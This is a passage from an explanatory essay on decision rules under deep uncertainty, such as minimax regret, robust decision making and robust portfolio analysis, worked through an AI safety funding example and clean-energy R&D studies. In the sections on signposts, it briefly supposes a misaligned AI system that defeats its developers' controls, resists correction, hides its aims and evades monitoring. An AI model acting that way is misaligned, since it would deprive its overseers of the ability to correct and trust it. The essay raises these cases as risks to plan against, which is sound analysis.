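Maximin keeps everyone on the established treatment, because the worst-case overall cure rate is 0.5 − 0.2*d*, which is highest when *d* is zero. In the funding example, maximin divided the money because each programme had its worst result in a different scenario. Here the established treatment does equally well in every scenario, and any use of the new one lowers the worst result. A cautious rule can therefore put everything into one option, as expected value does, but choose the opposite option.

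| Rule | Share on new treatment | Cure rate if new one cures 90% | Cure rate if new one cures 30% | Largest regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, mean of 60% | 1 | 90% | 30% | 20 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 77% | 37% | 13 |
| Satisficing, threshold 40% | 0 to 1/2 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 40% | 40 to 20 |
| Maximin | 0 | 50% | 50% | 40 |

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends minimax regret on the ground that a decision with small maximum regret is "uniformly near optimal across all states". This is a good reason to use the rule when the maximum is small. A maximum shortfall of 13 percentage points in the cure rate is smaller than that of the alternatives, but it is hard to call near optimal.

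### When minimax regret does not split

Under minimax regret, every patient gets the same treatment if it is at least as good as the other in every scenario. If the existing treatment cures 50% of patients, a new one that cures between 50% and 90% goes to everyone, and one that cures at most 50% goes to no one.

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) allows for exceptions to splitting when fixed costs are large. If running two treatments side by side lowered the cure rate by more than 6.7 points, the planner would do better to give everyone the new one, because the split's largest regret would then exceed 20 points. In the funding example, a second programme is worth having only if its overhead reduces the payoff by less than 1.33 units. A small foundation that would have to hire a second team of experts might well exceed that limit.

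Some people also object to giving different treatments to patients who are alike. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, and that societies already accept random tax audits and draft lotteries. The objection hardly applies to dividing a research budget, because the research is meant to protect the same people whichever programme gets the money.

Minimax regret guarantees a split only when there are two options. Suppose the funder finds a third programme that would yield 8 in M and 3 in U. Its regret is 2 in both scenarios, and no mixture has a lower maximum regret, so the funder following this rule gives it the whole budget.

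### Adding diminishing returns

The calculations so far assume linear returns. With the square-root returns used earlier, the best possible payoffs are about 10.20 in M and 5.10 in U, and the two regrets are equal when

10.20 − 10√*a* − 2√(1 − *a*) = 5.10 − √*a* − 5√(1 − *a*).

This gives alignment research about 60% of the budget. Expected value gives it 80% under the same returns, so the gap between the rules narrows from 33 percentage points to 20.

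With linear returns, minimax regret gave up 17% of expected value at the funder's best guess. With diminishing returns, it gives up about 2.4%, and in exchange the largest regret drops from 1.97 to 1.17. A funder who can't decide between the two rules on philosophical grounds therefore loses little by following either, provided that returns really diminish this fast.

Maximin's share for alignment research falls from 25% to 10%, away from the shares under the other two rules. It falls because the first money spent on alignment now achieves so much in M that a tenth of the budget raises the payoff there to the payoff in U.

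### Revising the split as results arrive

A planner who treats new groups of patients every year can learn from the earlier ones. Under Manski's adaptive minimax-regret rule, the planner reapplies the formula to each group, using the range that the evidence supports at the time, so no group makes a sacrifice for later ones. The split still works as an experiment if the planner assigns treatments at random.

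Manski gives the example of a school district that could add a summer preparatory programme before high school. Under the existing curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in the four years after middle school. At first, the district knows only that the average under the new programme must be between 0 and 4, so it enrols (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of students. A year later, 90% of them have passed their first year. That rules out any average below 0.9 or above 3.9, so the district enrols 40% of the next group.

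| Years of results | Possible average under new programme | Share of next group enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

In ordinary drug testing, by contrast, a company seeking US approval typically gives a new drug to two or three thousand people, even if millions have the disease. The result of a statistical test then determines whether everyone else can get it. Manski would expand a drug's use as the evidence improves. He also wants planners to track the outcomes they care about, such as heart attacks, rather than a convenient substitute such as cholesterol.

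A research funder can do part of this by recalculating its allocation when a programme turns out better or worse than expected. If early work showed that alignment research would achieve 6 in scenario M instead of 10, its largest advantage would fall from 8 to 4, and its share under minimax regret would fall from two-thirds to a half. Maximising expected value at the 60% best guess would still give alignment research all the funding, because it would lead by 4.0 to 3.2.

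A grant budget also can't be divided as finely as a group of patients. If it covers only two equal grants, alignment research cannot receive exactly two-thirds. Giving it both grants has a largest regret of 4, and so does giving one to each programme, so concentrating and splitting evenly tie under minimax regret.

The analogy is weakest on learning. The school district waits four years for a result that anyone can count, whereas safety researchers get feedback on methods but very little on threat models. A funder might therefore revise its shares among methods every year while hardly changing its split between misalignment and misuse.

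Funding AI safety also differs from treating patients because there is only one world to protect. Manski illustrates a split with an invented disease that kills everyone unless they get the right one of two drugs. Giving each drug to half the population guarantees that half survive. If misaligned AI is the danger, giving half the budget to alignment research at best achieves a smaller reduction in the chance of catastrophe, rather than saving half of humanity. Manski sees a related limit in climate policy, where governments can vary the rules from firm to firm but every firm's emissions affect the same climate. The arithmetic of the funding example still works if its payoffs measure reductions in risk, but a guaranteed reduction in risk is much less comforting than a guarantee that half the population survives.

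### Splitting because the evidence is noisy

Manski's formula takes the range as given. Later work asks what a planner should do with data that contain random error.

In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) find a reason to split even when enough data would show which treatment is better. Suppose a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth +1, a failure −1 and no treatment 0. The usual approach, which averages regret over the samples the planner might have drawn, leads to treating everyone. If one success had been a failure, it would lead to treating nobody. Kitagawa and colleagues instead average the square of regret, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Their minimax rule treats 54% of the population, and changing that one result lowers the share only to 46%.

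In a simulation with a single noisy observation of a treatment that works, the all-or-nothing rule produced the largest possible regret 16% of the time. The squared-regret rule came close to that maximum only 1.4% of the time, but its average regret was higher, at 0.21 against 0.16. This supports shifting money gradually when a funder is judging a young research field by a handful of early projects.

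Minimax regret may not determine a single split when the data are noisy and even unlimited data would leave the better option in doubt. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove in the *Review of Economic Studies* that if enough doubt would remain, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. All of them split the population after at least some results, but they can differ in which results lead to a split and what shares they assign. Two planners could therefore both follow minimax regret, look at the same data and choose quite different shares. Because many policies are hard to apply to only part of a population, Montiel Olea and colleagues single out the rule that splits least often. In their example of a government that judges a policy by its effects in other countries, this rule splits only when the estimated range for the policy's effect includes both benefit and harm,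 and not always then.

### Equal shares under high ambiguity

Some investors divide their money equally among assets. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, give conditions under which this is the cautious choice. Their investor has a best-guess model of returns but doubts it, and so considers every model within a certain distance of it. For each portfolio, the investor finds the model that makes it riskiest, then picks the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk. As the distance grows, the best portfolio approaches equal shares in every asset, whatever the best guess was.

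A simplified version of the funding example shows why. At the 60% best guess, programme A is worth 6.4 on average and programme B 3.2. Suppose these estimates may be too high by *x* and *y*, where *x*² + *y*² is at most *k*². The worst errors for a given split are those that hit the larger programme harder, and they reduce the payoff by *k*√(*a*² + (1 − *a*)²). That is *k* if all the money is in one programme and about 0.71*k* if the programmes share it equally. The funder then maximises

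3.2 + 3.2*a* − *k*√(*a*² + (1 − *a*)²).

A still gets everything up to *k* = 3.2. Its share falls to 69% at *k* = 6.4 and 54% at *k* = 32. But an error of 6.4 already means that alignment research might achieve nothing, so only a funder with almost no confidence in its own estimates should split almost equally.

The result also requires a limit on the combined error. If each estimate could be too high by *k* regardless of the other, the worst loss would be *k* under every split, and the funder would go back to giving everything to A. The options must also be about equally ambiguous. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, which applies the theorem to donations, makes an exception for a charity that looks robustly good when the others don't. Similarly, Pflug and Pohl (2017) point out in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* that financial analysts can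 often estimate the returns of individual assets accurately. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal do not recommend equal shares as a general strategy.

### Far-fetched scenarios

Minimax regret gives a scenario the same influence whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. Suppose the funder adds a scenario in which defence against misuse is worth 21 and alignment research 1. The largest advantage of misuse defence rises from 4 to 20, and alignment research's share falls from two-thirds to 8/28, or 29%. If the funder gave the new scenario a one-in-a-million chance, the expected values of the two options would barely change. Minimax regret seems badly suited to a field with so many speculative scenarios, because adding just one that is this unlikely can redirect more than a third of the budget.

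Manski's answer is that the list of scenarios has to be credible. In lectures titled *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) accepts that the list is subjective but denies that it is arbitrary, since theory and evidence can rule scenarios out. A planner who can't give exact probabilities may also be able to give upper and lower limits for them. (Expected value has trouble with remote scenarios as well, because large enough stakes can make up for any small probability.)

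Limits on the probabilities can change the split a great deal. Suppose the funder is confident that the probability of scenario M is between 20% and 80%, and treats the two limits like the opinions of two members of Savage's committee. The losses are 1.6*a* at 20% and 5.6(1 − *a*) at 80%, and the larger of the two is smallest when alignment research gets 78% of the budget. If the funder can raise the lower limit to 40%, alignment research is best at every probability in the range and gets the whole budget. In the running example, minimax regret splits the money only if the funder's range includes probabilities of misalignment below one-third.

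This reply answers much of the objection, but it brings probability back in a crude form, because a scenario the funder barely considers credible has full influence and one that falls just short has none. This matters less in medicine, where cure rates must lie between 0% and 100%. In Manski's problem, if the old treatment cures 50% of patients, even a planner who knows nothing about the new treatment would give it to half the patients. The payoffs of AI safety research have no such limits, so the split can depend on the most extreme estimates, which usually have the least evidence behind them.

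## Long-term policy planning at RAND: robust decision making and satisficing

Around 2000, analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision making (RDM), a way of planning under deep uncertainty that depends less on extreme estimates than minimax regret does. They test strategies in many simulated futures, find where they fail and revise them. They look for strategies that "perform reasonably well compared to the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios".

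Mogensen and Thorstad trace RDM to two older methods. In scenario-based planning, an organisation writes detailed stories about possible futures, usually only two or three to keep the exercise manageable, and plans for each. In assumption-based planning, it looks for the assumptions that, if false, would cause its plan to fail. RDM keeps both aims but uses a computer to generate the futures, so it can cover hundreds or thousands of them.

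### A century of growth and pollution

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method at length in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They tested it on sustainable development, asking what governments should do in the near term so that people can grow richer over the century without ruining the environment.

The analysts begin by listing the uncertainties, the options, the relationships that link them in a model, and the measures of success. The uncertainties in the 2003 study included how fast economies would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall without new policies. The options were different levels and kinds of environmental effort. For the model, Lempert and colleagues adapted a small simulation called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. They measured success in several ways, because some people care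 mainly about their own region and others about the whole world, and people disagree about how much environmental damage a gain in income is worth.

They then ran each strategy through many combinations of assumptions and recorded its regret. Staying on the present course did well if pollution per unit of output fell quickly by itself, but very badly if economic growth outran that improvement. Slightly greater effort still failed when growth was fast and technology improved slowly. The analysts therefore tried milestone strategies, in which governments would set an emissions target for a given date and adjust their effort to meet it. A strict milestone worked in many of the futures where the earlier strategies had failed, but became extremely expensive where pollution was costly to cut. The revised strategy added a safety valve, under which governments would relax the target if costs passed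 a limit. This kept regret low across a much wider range of futures than any fixed level of effort did.

In an earlier RAND study, from 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert modelled many energy users with different preferences and compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone and a combination. They could set some inputs precisely, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, but could give only a range for others. There were far too many combinations of inputs to run, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that represented the rest, and identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision.

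The study found that the combination could beat a tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper at scale or people learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depended on the probabilities of severe climate damage and of these effects on technology, and found the combination preferable when both were moderate or large. Policy makers who disagreed about the exact probabilities could therefore still agree on the policy. Finally, the analysts searched the full range of inputs for counterexamples, which could lead to a new strategy and another round of analysis.

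### Testing a safety budget

A safety funder could start with the same four lists. Its uncertainties would include which danger is real, how much each programme achieves and how soon powerful systems arrive. The options would be ways of dividing the money over time, and the model would link spending to reductions in risk. The funder might measure success by how much the chance of catastrophe falls, perhaps with a separate measure for lesser harms.

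The running example is small enough to test by hand. So far, alignment research (A) has been ahead by exactly 8 in scenario M, and defence against misuse (B) by exactly 4 in scenario U. Now A's lead in M can be anything from 2 to 14, and B's lead in U anything from 1 to 10, so a future consists of a scenario and the size of the lead in it. If the funder gives A a share *a*, its regret in M is (1 − *a*) times A's lead, and its regret in U is *a* times B's lead. A plan fails if its regret exceeds 3, though the funder could choose another limit.

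| Plan | Fails in M if A's lead exceeds | Fails in U if B's lead exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | never fails | 3 |
| Two-thirds to A | 9 | 4.5 |
| Half now, half after a correct sign | 18 | 9 |
| Half now, half after a misleading sign | 4.5 | 3.6 |

Giving everything to A fails in most U futures. Giving A two-thirds of the money fails whenever either programme turns out much better than expected, because that programme then has too little funding. No fixed split can prevent both failures, since giving more to one programme leaves less for the other.

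The funder can revise the plan by spending half the budget now, in the same two-to-one ratio, and holding the rest until there is a sign of which danger is real. If the sign is correct, A ends up with five-sixths of the total in M and one-third in U. The plan then succeeds in every M future and fails in U only if B's lead is above 9. If the sign is misleading, the plan does worse than the fixed two-thirds split in both scenarios. The funder would therefore next investigate how reliable the sign is, which did not matter for a one-off split.

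### Plans with signposts

Analysts call such an event a signpost when a plan names it in advance and states the response to it. A funder might decide now, for example, to move its reserve into alignment research if a deployed system defeats its developers' controls and resists correction, or into misuse defence if investigators confirm that criminals needed AI to carry out a serious attack. Manski's school district also changed its allocation as results arrived, but it recalculated each time from a formula. A plan with signposts sets the response before anyone has a reason to argue that the event doesn't count.

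At the original payoffs, a perfectly reliable signpost halves the largest regret of the minimax-regret split, from 2.67 to 1.33. It also raises the split's expected value at the 60% best guess from 5.33 to 6.67, more than the 6.4 from giving everything to A at once. A funder who maximises expected value would also adapt, spending the first half of the budget on A and the second half according to the signpost, for an expected value of 7.2.

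Real signposts will sometimes mislead. Suppose the sign is right three-quarters of the time, whichever scenario is real. If it points to misuse, the probability of M falls from 60% to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 1/3,

which is exactly the probability at which the two programmes are equally good. A funder who maximises expected value therefore gains nothing from this signpost. If the sign is right 90% of the time, following it raises expected value from 6.4 to 6.88. This assumes that money loses nothing by waiting. With the 90% signpost, holding back half the budget is worthwhile only if delayed money achieves at least 87% of what it would have achieved at once.

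The harder problem in AI safety is that a signpost's errors may not be random. A misaligned system that hides its aims would leave no sign in the scenario where the funder most needs one, and an attack using AI might draw money to research on misuse in either scenario. Some signs could also come too late for research to help. A better signpost might be an ability that a system would need before it could cause the catastrophe, such as evading close monitoring, because researchers can test for it while there is still time to respond.

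The programmes must also be able to use the money when it comes. If the funder closes its misuse programme and dismisses the staff, it can't usefully send half its budget there two years later. An adaptive plan may therefore include a small grant to a programme that looks second best today, to keep the option of expanding it. With linear returns, no single-year calculation, including expected value, would show why that grant is worth making.

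### Reddel's proposal for AI governance

In *Rebooting AI governance* (2023), Max Reddel proposed applying these methods to AI policy. He had introduced them to policy researchers in *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, based on a talk he gave in 2022. Under his proposal, analysts would first build an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, governments, the public and perhaps AI systems each follow their own rules and react to one another. They would then use an algorithm to search for good combinations of policies, and finally test those combinations in tens of thousands of futures.

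The uncertain inputs might include how quickly AI abilities grow, how much computing power an advanced system needs and how many laboratories work in secret. The possible policies include audits, licences, monitoring of the chip supply and spending on alignment research. The search would focus on futures in which existing policies do badly. It would keep the combinations of policies that can't improve on one measure, such as safety, without doing worse on another, such as the cost of compliance. Decision makers would then weigh the trade-offs between these options and choose according to their own values.

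Reddel outlined analyses of two problems, fairness and existential risk, and described both as rough and preliminary. At the time he knew of no study that had used decision making under deep uncertainty for AI governance. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* is also a research plan. It suggests starting with a software model of the parts of the system that interest many AI policy organisations, then designing policies that can adapt as events unfold.

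One reader asked Reddel how his approach differed from MTAIR, a project that maps the arguments about risks from advanced AI. The MTAIR researchers planned to turn their map into a model that would estimate quantities such as the probability of a given catastrophe, which a funder could use to maximise expected value. Reddel's approach uses a model to find which assumptions make a policy fail, so the model can be useful even if nobody believes the result of any single run.

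The model still has to represent the right mechanisms. Climate modellers can check parts of their models against measurements, but nobody has data on how governments and companies behave once AI systems exceed human abilities. If the analysts have misunderstood how a laboratory would respond to a dangerous discovery, the same mistake will affect all ten thousand simulated futures. A funder would probably learn more from a small model of its own grants, where it can question every assumption, than from a large model of the world.

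### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Robust decision making (RDM) alone doesn't tell a funder which plan to choose. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs for decision makers to consider. The philosopher Casey Helgeson has argued that research of this kind is mainly about how to frame decisions. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that an analyst needs some idea of a good decision to know which results to show. In practice, RAND's analysts favour robust satisficing, which means choosing the plan that is good enough over the widest range of scenarios.

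One argument for robustness, described earlier, is that a plan chosen on best-guess probabilities may do badly under others that the evidence also allows. A second is that a plan that is satisfactory in all the known scenarios might also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in one that nobody has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this second argument but are unsure whether they would endorse it. It seems more convincing for work that helps in several ways, such as better monitoring of AI systems, than for a budget divided between two narrow programmes, which may cover both known dangers and still do nothing about a third.

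Mogensen and Thorstad first challenge the idea of the "widest range" of futures. Comparing ranges requires a way to measure them, and a measure that gives every set of futures a share of the total looks very much like a probability. Under deep uncertainty, no such probability is supposed to be available.

Suppose the funder in the running example simulates equal numbers of M and U futures, with the leads spread evenly over their ranges. The fixed split that succeeds most often gives A 79% of the budget. It succeeds in every M future and 31% of U futures, or 66% overall. A split that gives A only 30% succeeds in every U future and 19% of M futures, or 60% overall. If fewer than 46% of the simulated futures were M futures, the second split would succeed more often. The share of M futures in the simulation therefore affects the decision just as a probability of misalignment would, even though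 the funder never stated one.

Analysts often sample each range evenly to avoid neglecting any part of it. This is sensible for exploration, because a rare future may reveal a weakness that the analyst can fix. But sampling futures evenly doesn't justify weighting them equally in the final choice.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the challenge may be answerable. The funder needs no measure when one plan succeeds in every future where another does and in some others too, because it covers the wider range however the futures are counted. In the table above, the plan with a correct signpost beats the fixed two-thirds split in this way. But the splits that give A 79% and 30% succeed in different futures, so the funder has to weigh one set against the other. It could try many ways of counting and see whether the choice changes, which it does here.

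A planner can also judge plans across different probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad allow a plan to be satisfactory in a particular state of the world or under a particular set of probabilities. With the original payoffs, suppose a plan is good enough if its expected value is within 2 of the best available. Giving A everything meets this standard if the probability of M is above about 17%. Giving A three-quarters does so above about 11%, and no other split meets the standard over a wider range of probabilities.

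Robust satisficing splits the funding where Starr's criterion concentrates it. Starr counted the probabilities at which a plan is best, whereas robust satisficing counts those at which it is nearly best, so the funder accepts a slightly worse result if misalignment is likely in exchange for an acceptable one if it is less likely. The method still has to treat equal stretches of the probability range as equally important. This is the original difficulty applied to probabilities instead of futures, and it may do less harm there because the funder no longer has to decide how many M futures to simulate.

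### Why good enough might beat best

The second challenge is that a funder who accepts robustness as a goal need not satisfice, because they could care about doing well across many futures without setting a threshold for acceptable performance. Mogensen and Thorstad call this "robust optimizing" and see no strict logical connection between robustness and satisficing.

Their defence of satisficing draws on voting theory. In approval voting, which Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn championed, each voter marks every acceptable candidate, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting with scenarios as the voters and plans as the candidates. Choosing the plan that is best in the most scenarios works like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite.

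That kind of election can split the vote. Suppose alignment research is best in four of ten futures and misuse defence in the other six, and neither is good enough where the other is best. Misuse defence wins, but if the misuse team instead submits two almost identical proposals, each best in three of its six futures, alignment research wins by four to three, although nothing about either danger has changed. If the funder counts the futures in which a proposal is good enough, both misuse proposals score six and still beat alignment research. The difference matters because grantmakers can often divide the same work into proposals in several ways.

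Counting how often each option is the favourite also gives no credit to good compromises. The third programme discussed earlier yields 8 in M and 3 in U. It is never the best option in the running example, so it gets no votes, but its regret is only 2 in either scenario. A robust satisficer with a regret limit of 3 would approve it in both.

These are advantages over counting favourites, but counting favourites is a rather weak alternative. A funder could instead minimise average regret over the simulated futures. Because the best payoff in each future doesn't depend on the funder's plan, this is the same as maximising the average payoff, which is expected value with equal weights. This rule avoids vote-splitting and can choose a compromise. Here it gives everything to A, with an average regret of 2.75. Robust satisficing selects the 79% split, which has a higher average regret of 3.02 but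 succeeds in 66% of futures, compared with 61% for giving everything to A.

That exchange makes sense if a regret above 3 would mean missing a real limit, such as the minimum protection needed to prevent a catastrophe. If 3 is just a convenient number, a plan that exceeds it by 0.1 is hardly worse than one that barely passes, and counting successes throws away information about how well each plan does.

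Election officials have good reason to discard such information, because they cannot reliably compare how strongly two voters feel. A funder is in the same position if its futures come from different models, or if its advisers value outcomes so differently that their scores have no common unit. In those cases the voting defence is fairly strong, and it suits studies like RAND's 2003 study, which used several measures of success. It is much weaker in the running example, where a unit of payoff means the same amount of good in every scenario. A funder who trusts those units can use the simulations to find weaknesses and design signposts, and still choose among the resulting plans by expected value.

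## Choosing an energy research portfolio when experts disagree

RAND's analysts simulated futures without saying how likely each one was. Governments that fund clean-energy research have more information. Experts will give them probabilities for how much a given amount of funding would cut the cost of a solar panel or a nuclear plant, but these probabilities differ between groups of experts. Erin Baker, an engineering researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and her co-authors have applied several decision rules to the same expert estimates, so we can see how much the choice of rule matters for a realistic research budget.

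### From research spending to the cost of a climate target

The estimates come from three expert elicitations, structured surveys in which experts give probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single forecast. Teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and FEEM, an Italian research foundation, carried them out independently between about 2008 and 2013. The surveys covered solar panels, nuclear fission, liquid biofuels, bioelectricity (electricity from plant matter), and carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps and buries carbon dioxide. The experts estimated how each technology would perform by 2030 under low, medium or high public research funding.

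*Too Early to Pick Winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports that the experts expected diminishing returns, with median cost reductions of around 20% for most of the technologies. The teams disagreed so widely that Anadon and colleagues thought a broad portfolio might be the best option.

Cheaper nuclear power is worth less if solar power becomes cheaper still, so the researchers also needed to know how the technologies would compete. They used GCAM, a large model of the world's energy system and economy, to calculate what it would cost to meet a climate target for given costs and efficiencies of the five technologies. Three funding levels for each technology make 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios, too many to run separately for every team, so they ran the model on 1,000 combinations of costs and efficiencies. They then reweighted the results by how likely each team's experts thought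 each combination was under each portfolio.

This second step can overturn a ranking based on how much experts expect each technology to improve. Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015), in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, found that, by the Harvard team's estimates, CCS would improve the most. Yet the best portfolio based on those estimates included only low funding for CCS under every climate policy they tried.

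### Three rules and three budgets

Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis compared three ways of handling the disagreement. The first was to average the teams' beliefs and minimise expected cost. The second was to find each portfolio's highest expected cost under any team's beliefs, then choose the portfolio for which that figure was lowest. This is maximin with beliefs in place of scenarios. The third was minimax regret, with regret measured against the best portfolio under each team's beliefs.

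The worst-case rule tended to choose smaller investments. Minimax regret led to more spending than the worst-case rule, the averaged beliefs or most individual teams' beliefs. Under the strictest climate target, the three approaches differed mainly on nuclear power and carbon capture and storage, and to some extent on bioenergy.

Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, used the three elicitations again and published enough detail to compare the rules for each technology. In the table, research spending is in millions of dollars a year for 20 years, and the other figures are the total cost of meeting a 2°C target, in trillions of dollars.

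| | Averaged beliefs (equal weights) | Minimax regret | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.7 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Nuclear | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| CCS | 17.1 | 17.1 | 168.1 |
| Bioelectricity | 16.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Biofuels | 3.7 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| **Total research spending** | **58.6** | **77.5** | **238.6** |
| Average cost over the three teams | 20.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| Highest cost under any team | 24.4 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
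| Largest regret | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

Unlike the funder in the running example, these planners choose the total budget as well as how to split it. Research costs so little compared with meeting the target that its price hardly affects the choice. The largest budget in the table costs society about $11 billion more than the smallest over 20 years, even though the researchers count each research dollar four times to allow for other work it might have paid for. The cost of meeting the target differs between portfolios by hundreds of billions of dollars.

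Minimax regret spreads the money most evenly, with no technology getting more than 26%, while the worst-case rule puts 70% into CCS. The FEEM estimates are the most pessimistic for every portfolio with published costs, so the worst-case rule picks the portfolio that does best on those estimates. It gives no weight to the extra $4.9 trillion this portfolio would cost if the UMass estimates were right. FEEM's experts were also never asked about CCS. In 2015 the researchers filled that gap with estimates pooled from the other teams. If they did so again in 2020, a rule meant to be cautious put most of the money into CCS without any CCS estimate from the team whose figures determined the choice.

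Neither minimax regret nor the worst-case rule inherently leads to more spending. Minimax regret led to more spending than the worst-case rule in the 2015 comparison, but only a third as much in the 2020 one. The 2015 comparison required biofuels and bioelectricity to have the same funding level under both rules, which excluded the portfolio that was best under the worst-case rule in 2020. It also counted climate damages and used a different discount rate.

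There is also more than one way to average the experts' beliefs. With equal weights, the planner supposes that one of the three teams is right about everything and gives each a one-third chance. Pooling the estimates separately for each technology also allows for futures where UMass is right about nuclear power and Harvard about solar. *Robust Energy Technology Policy* (Baker, 2018) lists the results for both methods. The best budget is $59 million a year with equal weights and $234 million with pooled estimates, and three-quarters of the larger budget goes to nuclear research. This gap is far wider than the one between equal weights and minimax regret.

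Some of the disagreement may come from the calculation itself. Two of the published portfolios differ only in whether biofuels get low or medium funding, a difference of $2.3 million a year. On the UMass estimates, the extra money saves $4.7 trillion, but on the Harvard estimates it adds $0.5 trillion to the cost of meeting the target. A little more biofuel research seems unlikely to do that much harm. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 1,000 combinations may represent the UMass figures for biofuel and CCS efficiency poorly. The worst-case portfolio gives biofuels the minimum, so its large regret may depend on this sampling problem.

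The results also can't show whether a government should stop funding a technology. Even the lowest funding level was a small budget, so every portfolio funded all five technologies.

An earlier study, *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy* (Baker and Solak, 2011), suggests that some kinds of uncertainty matter much less to how a budget is divided. When it varied the risk in climate damages, the best portfolio for a given budget was highly diversified and its composition hardly changed, but the best total budget did change. This is plausible because worse climate damage can make all low-carbon technologies more valuable at once, whereas the three teams disagreed about how the technologies compared. Similarly, a funder unsure how bad an AI catastrophe would be may find it harder to set the total budget than to divide it, unless the uncertainty is greater for one threat than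 for the others.

### Keeping every portfolio that might be best

Baker, Bosetti and Salo proposed Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis for groups that can't agree on which experts to believe or which decision rule to use. The analyst first calculates how well each portfolio does under each set of beliefs, then removes the ones that nobody has a reason to choose. If V(*x*, *f*) is the expected payoff of portfolio *x* under beliefs *f*, then *x* belief-dominates another portfolio *y* when

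V(*x*, *f*) ≥ V(*y*, *f*) for every *f* under consideration, and V(*x*, *f*) > V(*y*, *f*) for at least one.

This is Savage's test for discarding inadmissible options, with sets of beliefs in place of scenarios. The analyst drops every dominated portfolio and checks which investments appear in those that remain. The planner should fund the investments that appear in all of them, called the core, and reject the exterior investments, which appear in none. The others are borderline, and the parties can negotiate over them or look for more evidence.

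This example shows why the method can settle part of a budget and leave the rest open. Suppose the AI safety funder can afford two of four grants of equal size, whose payoffs can be added together. Grants A and B have the payoffs used throughout. Grant C is the third programme discussed earlier, which might pay for better monitoring of AI systems, and is worth 8 in scenario M and 3 in U. Grant D is worth 2 in either scenario. One adviser puts the probability of M at 60% and another at 30%.

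| Pair of grants | Expected payoff, first adviser (60%) | Expected payoff, second adviser (30%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 12.4 | 8.2 | Keep |
| B and C | 9.2 | 8.6 | Keep |
| A and B | 9.6 | 7.8 | Drop |
| A and D | 8.4 | 5.7 | Drop |
| C and D | 8.0 | 6.5 | Drop |
| B and D | 5.2 | 6.1 | Drop |

Both advisers prefer the pair A and C to each of the four dropped pairs. The funder can therefore pay for C now and reject D while the advisers argue over whether A or B should get the second grant. C is in the core even though the first adviser would rather fund A, because both advisers think C is better than B.

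The method doesn't measure how much better one pair is than another. B and C stay on the list because the second adviser thinks they are better than A and C by 0.4, although the first thinks they are worse by 3.2. Both averaging the two opinions and minimax regret would favour A and C. A funder who trusts the numbers would lose useful information by treating the two remaining pairs as equals.

The core can also disappear when another adviser is added. If a third adviser puts the probability of M at 10%, the advisers no longer all rate A and B below A and C, so A and B return to the list. No grant is then in every remaining pair, but D is still in none of them.

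### The robust energy investments

Of the 243 energy portfolios, 13 remained. All 13 included high funding for bioelectricity and at least medium funding for nuclear power, so Baker and colleagues regard these as the robust investments. Solar, biofuels and CCS each appeared at all three funding levels.

High funding for bioelectricity and medium funding for nuclear power together cost $36 million a year, which is 62% of the budget under equally weighted beliefs but only 15% of the worst-case budget. A government could start both programmes without deciding which team to trust, but might still have most of its money left to allocate.

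The set includes at least one best choice under each of the rules the researchers considered, so the parties don't have to agree on a rule first. It also includes compromises that weren't the best choice under any rule. One of these costs $61 million a year. When the researchers tried thousands of ways of weighting the three teams, it was among the best four portfolios half the time and rarely worse than sixth. The portfolio that was best with equal weights sometimes fell to tenth.

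By the published costs, three of the 13 portfolios are each worse than another on the list under all three teams' beliefs. They are probably on the list because the calculation also included the pooled estimates, which Baker's slides show as a fourth set of beliefs. On those estimates, one of the three is better than the portfolio that otherwise beats it by only $1 billion out of about $21 trillion. Removing all three wouldn't change which investments are robust, so the advice doesn't depend on them.

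The results depend on how the researchers set up the problem. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2022) combined the three teams' estimates with three models of climate damage, making nine sets of beliefs. Under a carbon tax of $125 a tonne, 16 of the 243 portfolios remained. High funding for bioelectricity was still robust, and high funding for solar became robust. Medium funding for nuclear power was no longer robust, because some of the remaining portfolios gave nuclear the minimum.

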